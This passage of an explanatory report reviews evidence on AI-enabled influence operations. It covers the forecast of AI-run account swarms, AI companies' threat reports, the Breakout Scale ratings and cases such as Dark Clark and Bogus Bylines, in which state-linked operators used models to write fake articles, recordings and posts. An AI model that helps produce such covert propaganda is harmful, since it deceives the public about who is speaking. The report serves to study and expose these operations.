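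Sceptics also point to how little AI content fact-checkers find. The 2026 edition reports that only around 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. That figure is Meta's own, for its platforms during the 2024 elections, so it is two years old and comes from a company with an interest in reassuring people. Like WIRED's database of election deepfakes, it also misses any AI content that nobody recognised. It is still decent evidence that obvious AI fakes had not flooded Meta's platforms in 2024.

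The report says little about the newer fear of AI swarms, which Schroeder and colleagues described in *Science* in 2026. A swarm is a large set of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities, join online communities and coordinate to make an opinion look popular. Such accounts would try to reach people by joining the communities they already use. They could also rely largely on opinions, which fact-checkers do not flag. The article is a forecast, however, and swarms face obstacles. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten identity checks as AI improves, and a swarm that keeps losing accounts has to rebuild trust.

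Propagandists could also hope that the people they persuade will spread the message. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations. Talking to a model that debunked a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on what people wrote, but talking to one that promoted it had little effect. If people behave the same way on real platforms, an operation that plants a false belief would still have to pay to reach each new person.

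Tadepalli (2026) draws the sceptical conclusion more firmly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to models that out-argue champion debaters, so if persuasion on this scale worked outside experiments, its effects should be visible. This is a fair reason to doubt dramatic effects, but a much weaker reason to doubt small ones. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so pollsters would probably not notice if a covert campaign shifted national opinion by one point.

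## AI companies' reports on state influence operations

The companies that run AI models can see what propagandists ask the models to do, which surveys and experiments miss. OpenAI has published reports on such users since 2024. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, publish similar reports.

### How a company finds an operation

An AI company may notice an influence operation while somebody is still planning it and writing the material, whereas a social media company usually notices only once the posts are circulating. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its investigators use automated systems that flag usage that looks like preparation for a campaign, as well as tips from outsiders. A tip from All Eyes On Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenary group, led Anthropic to a Russian speaker in the Central African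 Republic who was producing pro-Russian scripts for a local radio station.

Investigators then try to work out who the user is. Three Iranian users hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they told Claude where they worked, and their documents carried their institutions' branding. Anthropic found matching public information about the people involved. Customers are often harder to identify than operators. Anthropic traced one network of invented news sites to a French advertising agency, but could not confirm who had paid the agency.

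Next, investigators search the web for text that the model wrote. Anthropic found an exact match on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet. The company then bans the accounts and passes identifying details to other companies and sometimes to the authorities. Bans don't always stop an operator. One in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts while inventing at least 300 news stories for livestreams aimed at rural viewers.

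### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate how far an operation spread on a six-category scale that Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Nimmo was then director of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. He now investigates influence operations for OpenAI.

| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
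| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, with mainstream media amplifying it |
| Five | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Nimmo based the categories on evidence that outsiders can observe, because investigators rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve. Brookings explains that analysts can use the scale without measuring whether the targets' behavior changed. A story can therefore spread widely enough to reach Category Five without convincing anyone.

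Companies rate their own cases and don't always apply the definitions consistently. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a platform with about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. Anthropic rated this case Category Two because the content had appeared on several platforms without reaching real communities. It rated the Bangladeshi livestreams Category Three, although it had found no sign that they reached a wider audience either. Both cases look like Category Two by Nimmo's definition.

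*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale works for operations meant to go viral and less well for those that don't need wide exposure. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators cloned a real activist's account and used the clone to talk live with his contacts inside Iran. One such conversation could put someone in serious danger and still rank no higher than Category One.

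### OpenAI's record up to August 2026

In May 2024 OpenAI described five influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. They had used its models to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, translate text and debug simple code. None rose above Category Two. Nimmo told NPR (Michigan Public, 2024) that the operators were mixing AI with human work, and that AI did not solve their main problem, which was distribution.

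In a June 2025 report, OpenAI placed an operation it called VAGue Focus at the low end of Category Two, even though one of the operation's X accounts had 17,000 followers. That account was created in 2014, posted for three days and then went silent until 2024. The operators had probably taken it over from someone else, so its followers were poor evidence of an audience. OpenAI had too little evidence to judge the operation's covert activity, which included attempts to trick individuals.

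By October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks of all kinds, including scams and hacking groups. Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that every case involved "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WPTV, a Florida television station. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more of these users were combining several companies' models. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed meant for a different model.

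In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described Chinese "cyber special operations". The OpenAI user involved was associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the targets included Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI could see only part of the work directly because the operator also used other AI models.

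OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covered two groups of accounts that the company traced to China. One group wrote posts blaming AI data centres for rising electricity prices in the United States. The other spread a false claim that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Both campaigns stayed in Category One.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes users in Russia who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favorably. The users had ChatGPT write social media posts advertising the institute, but OpenAI's models did not write the articles on its website. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copied from other publications, some with the wrong author's name. Others seemed to be machine translations.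 One referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light instead of the German "Ampel".

The posts drew few views, although the operators' Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, contained the company's first high ratings. The report covered a Russian operation in Latin America, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, and an Iranian operation, which it named Bogus Bylines.

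Dark Clark takes its name from Mia Clark, the invented head of a think tank called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operators discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire, which persuaded OpenAI that they were running the centre and not merely watching it. The local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the staff also did much of the writing themselves.

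The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to issue a denial. If ChatGPT wrote the script, AI contributed directly to the false story, but a person could have written the script in a few minutes.

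The Category Five rating depends on a different episode. The operators reported that they had posed as a regional education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet and then a Polish news site covered one such event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

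A member of the European Parliament is close enough to the "political candidates" in Nimmo's definition, so the rating is defensible. One could argue for Category Six, because the school took concrete action by holding the event. But it is uncertain whether the Russians caused the event. Anyone can check the news stories and the politician's reaction, but the account of the fake email comes from the operators, who wanted to impress their boss. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for other events they had nothing to do with, and it warned readers not to take their claims of impact at face value.

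Even if the operators did cause it, the story reached Poland because of an impersonated official, a willing school, news outlets in two countries and an old national grievance, not because of AI. The operation used AI, so readers can easily mistake its Category Five rating for a rating of AI's effect.

AI had a more important role in Bogus Bylines. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to pitch them to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One writer could produce that many, fewer than two a week, so the operators did not need AI for volume. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made their language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar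 Iranian operation would have found harder a few years ago. Inside Syria Media Center had used invented journalists before there were language models.

OpenAI rated the article campaign Category Four, a rating for operations whose content is amplified by mainstream media. Calling some of the outlets mainstream is generous. One invented author posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without review. But NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors at the British outlet Middle East Monitor, and one publication that carried the operation's work had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

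The same operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention and which OpenAI rated Category Two. The comparison is useful because the people and the model were the same, and the main difference was who published the text. OpenAI has now exposed 30 covert influence operations and finds that those that get into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

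### Anthropic's and Google's cases

Anthropic first reported a commercial "influence-as-a-service" network in 2025. Its operators sold political campaigns to paying clients and used Claude both to write content and to decide when more than a hundred fake accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts. OpenAI linked the network to one it had named A2Z, so the two companies had apparently found the same operators.

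Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine more cases. In one, LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts posted comments to promote them. Most of the articles drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two. LKM published about ninety times as many articles as Bogus Bylines, but its content did not spread as far by these ratings.

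The operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because it had a radio station, which the Wagner Group had set up and funded in 2017. The scripts reached listeners, but the operation owned the station and did not have to fool an independent editor to air them. Claude also scored the journalists' articles, recommended whom to keep or dismiss, and drafted employment contracts that demanded political loyalty. It refused requests to name real people as militants, which were meant to get the security forces to act against them, and the operator switched to anonymous sources instead.

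In February 2026, Google's threat researchers similarly found that influence operators were using Gemini for research, writing and translation. They saw productivity gains but no breakthrough capabilities.

### One site before and after AI

Company reports can't show what an operation would have achieved without AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring this in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, published in *PNAS Nexus*. They compared articles that a Russian-linked propaganda site published before and after it started using generative AI.

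The site published more disinformation after it adopted AI, and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers ran a survey experiment with articles from both periods and found that the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones, which fits the earlier experiments on propaganda articles.

This is better evidence about AI than any Breakout rating, because it compares a real operation with its own past. But it covers only one site, and the operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as their budget or targets. The experiment also did not test whether the extra articles reached an audience.

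### What the companies cannot see and what outsiders can check

The companies can report only the operations they catch, and careless operators are easier to catch. Dark Clark's operators described their own work in ChatGPT, and Linvill noted that this shortcut helped expose them. More disciplined operators would leave fewer traces, and those who use open-weight models leave none with the developer.

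It is hard to tell whether this makes the threat look smaller or larger than it is. The operations that escape notice may be the most skilful, in which case the low ratings are too reassuring. But an operation that reaches millions of people gives journalists and social media companies more chances to find it, whichever model it uses, so many of the missing operations may have gone unnoticed because hardly anyone saw their content.

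The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, rather than as typical misuse. The higher ratings in 2026 could therefore mean that operators have improved, that investigators have become better at tracing content, or that OpenAI came across two unusual groups.

Attribution is another difficulty because outsiders can't read the prompts or see the account records. The Burke Institute issued an angry, unsigned statement disputing *Le Monde*'s coverage of OpenAI's findings, but people outside OpenAI could check much of that case. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, where she works, and that none of them had heard of it. UNICEF denied being a partner. Using information shared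 by OpenAI, Meta took action against related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and found that the operators had tried to plant papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic sites.

Outsiders confirmed parts of other cases too. All Eyes On Wagner independently identified the people behind the Central African operation. Anthropic tied that operation to Politology, an organisation that grew out of Wagner's influence business, and OpenAI found signs of a connection between Politology and Dark Clark. Fact-checkers and government officials had publicly responded to several of the Dark Clark fakes before OpenAI published anything. This is good evidence that the operations existed and reasonable evidence about who ran some of them, but it doesn't show that they changed anyone's opinion.

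OpenAI's own interests matter most in the data-centre case, because the company needs new data centres. When it reported the campaign, it described AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership". Linking opposition to data centres with a foreign government is convenient for OpenAI, even if every detail is accurate. The campaign was deceptive about who was posting, but complaining about electricity prices is not disinformation in itself.

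OpenAI acknowledged that the campaign exploited existing public concerns, and it found no sign that the posts had shifted opinion or spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity. The coverage was less careful. The headline of SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* goes well beyond what OpenAI claimed, though the article cites a Gallup poll that found real public opposition. Most people who know about the campaign probably heard of it from OpenAI or the press, and some may now suspect that a neighbour who objects to a data centre is repeating Chinese propaganda.
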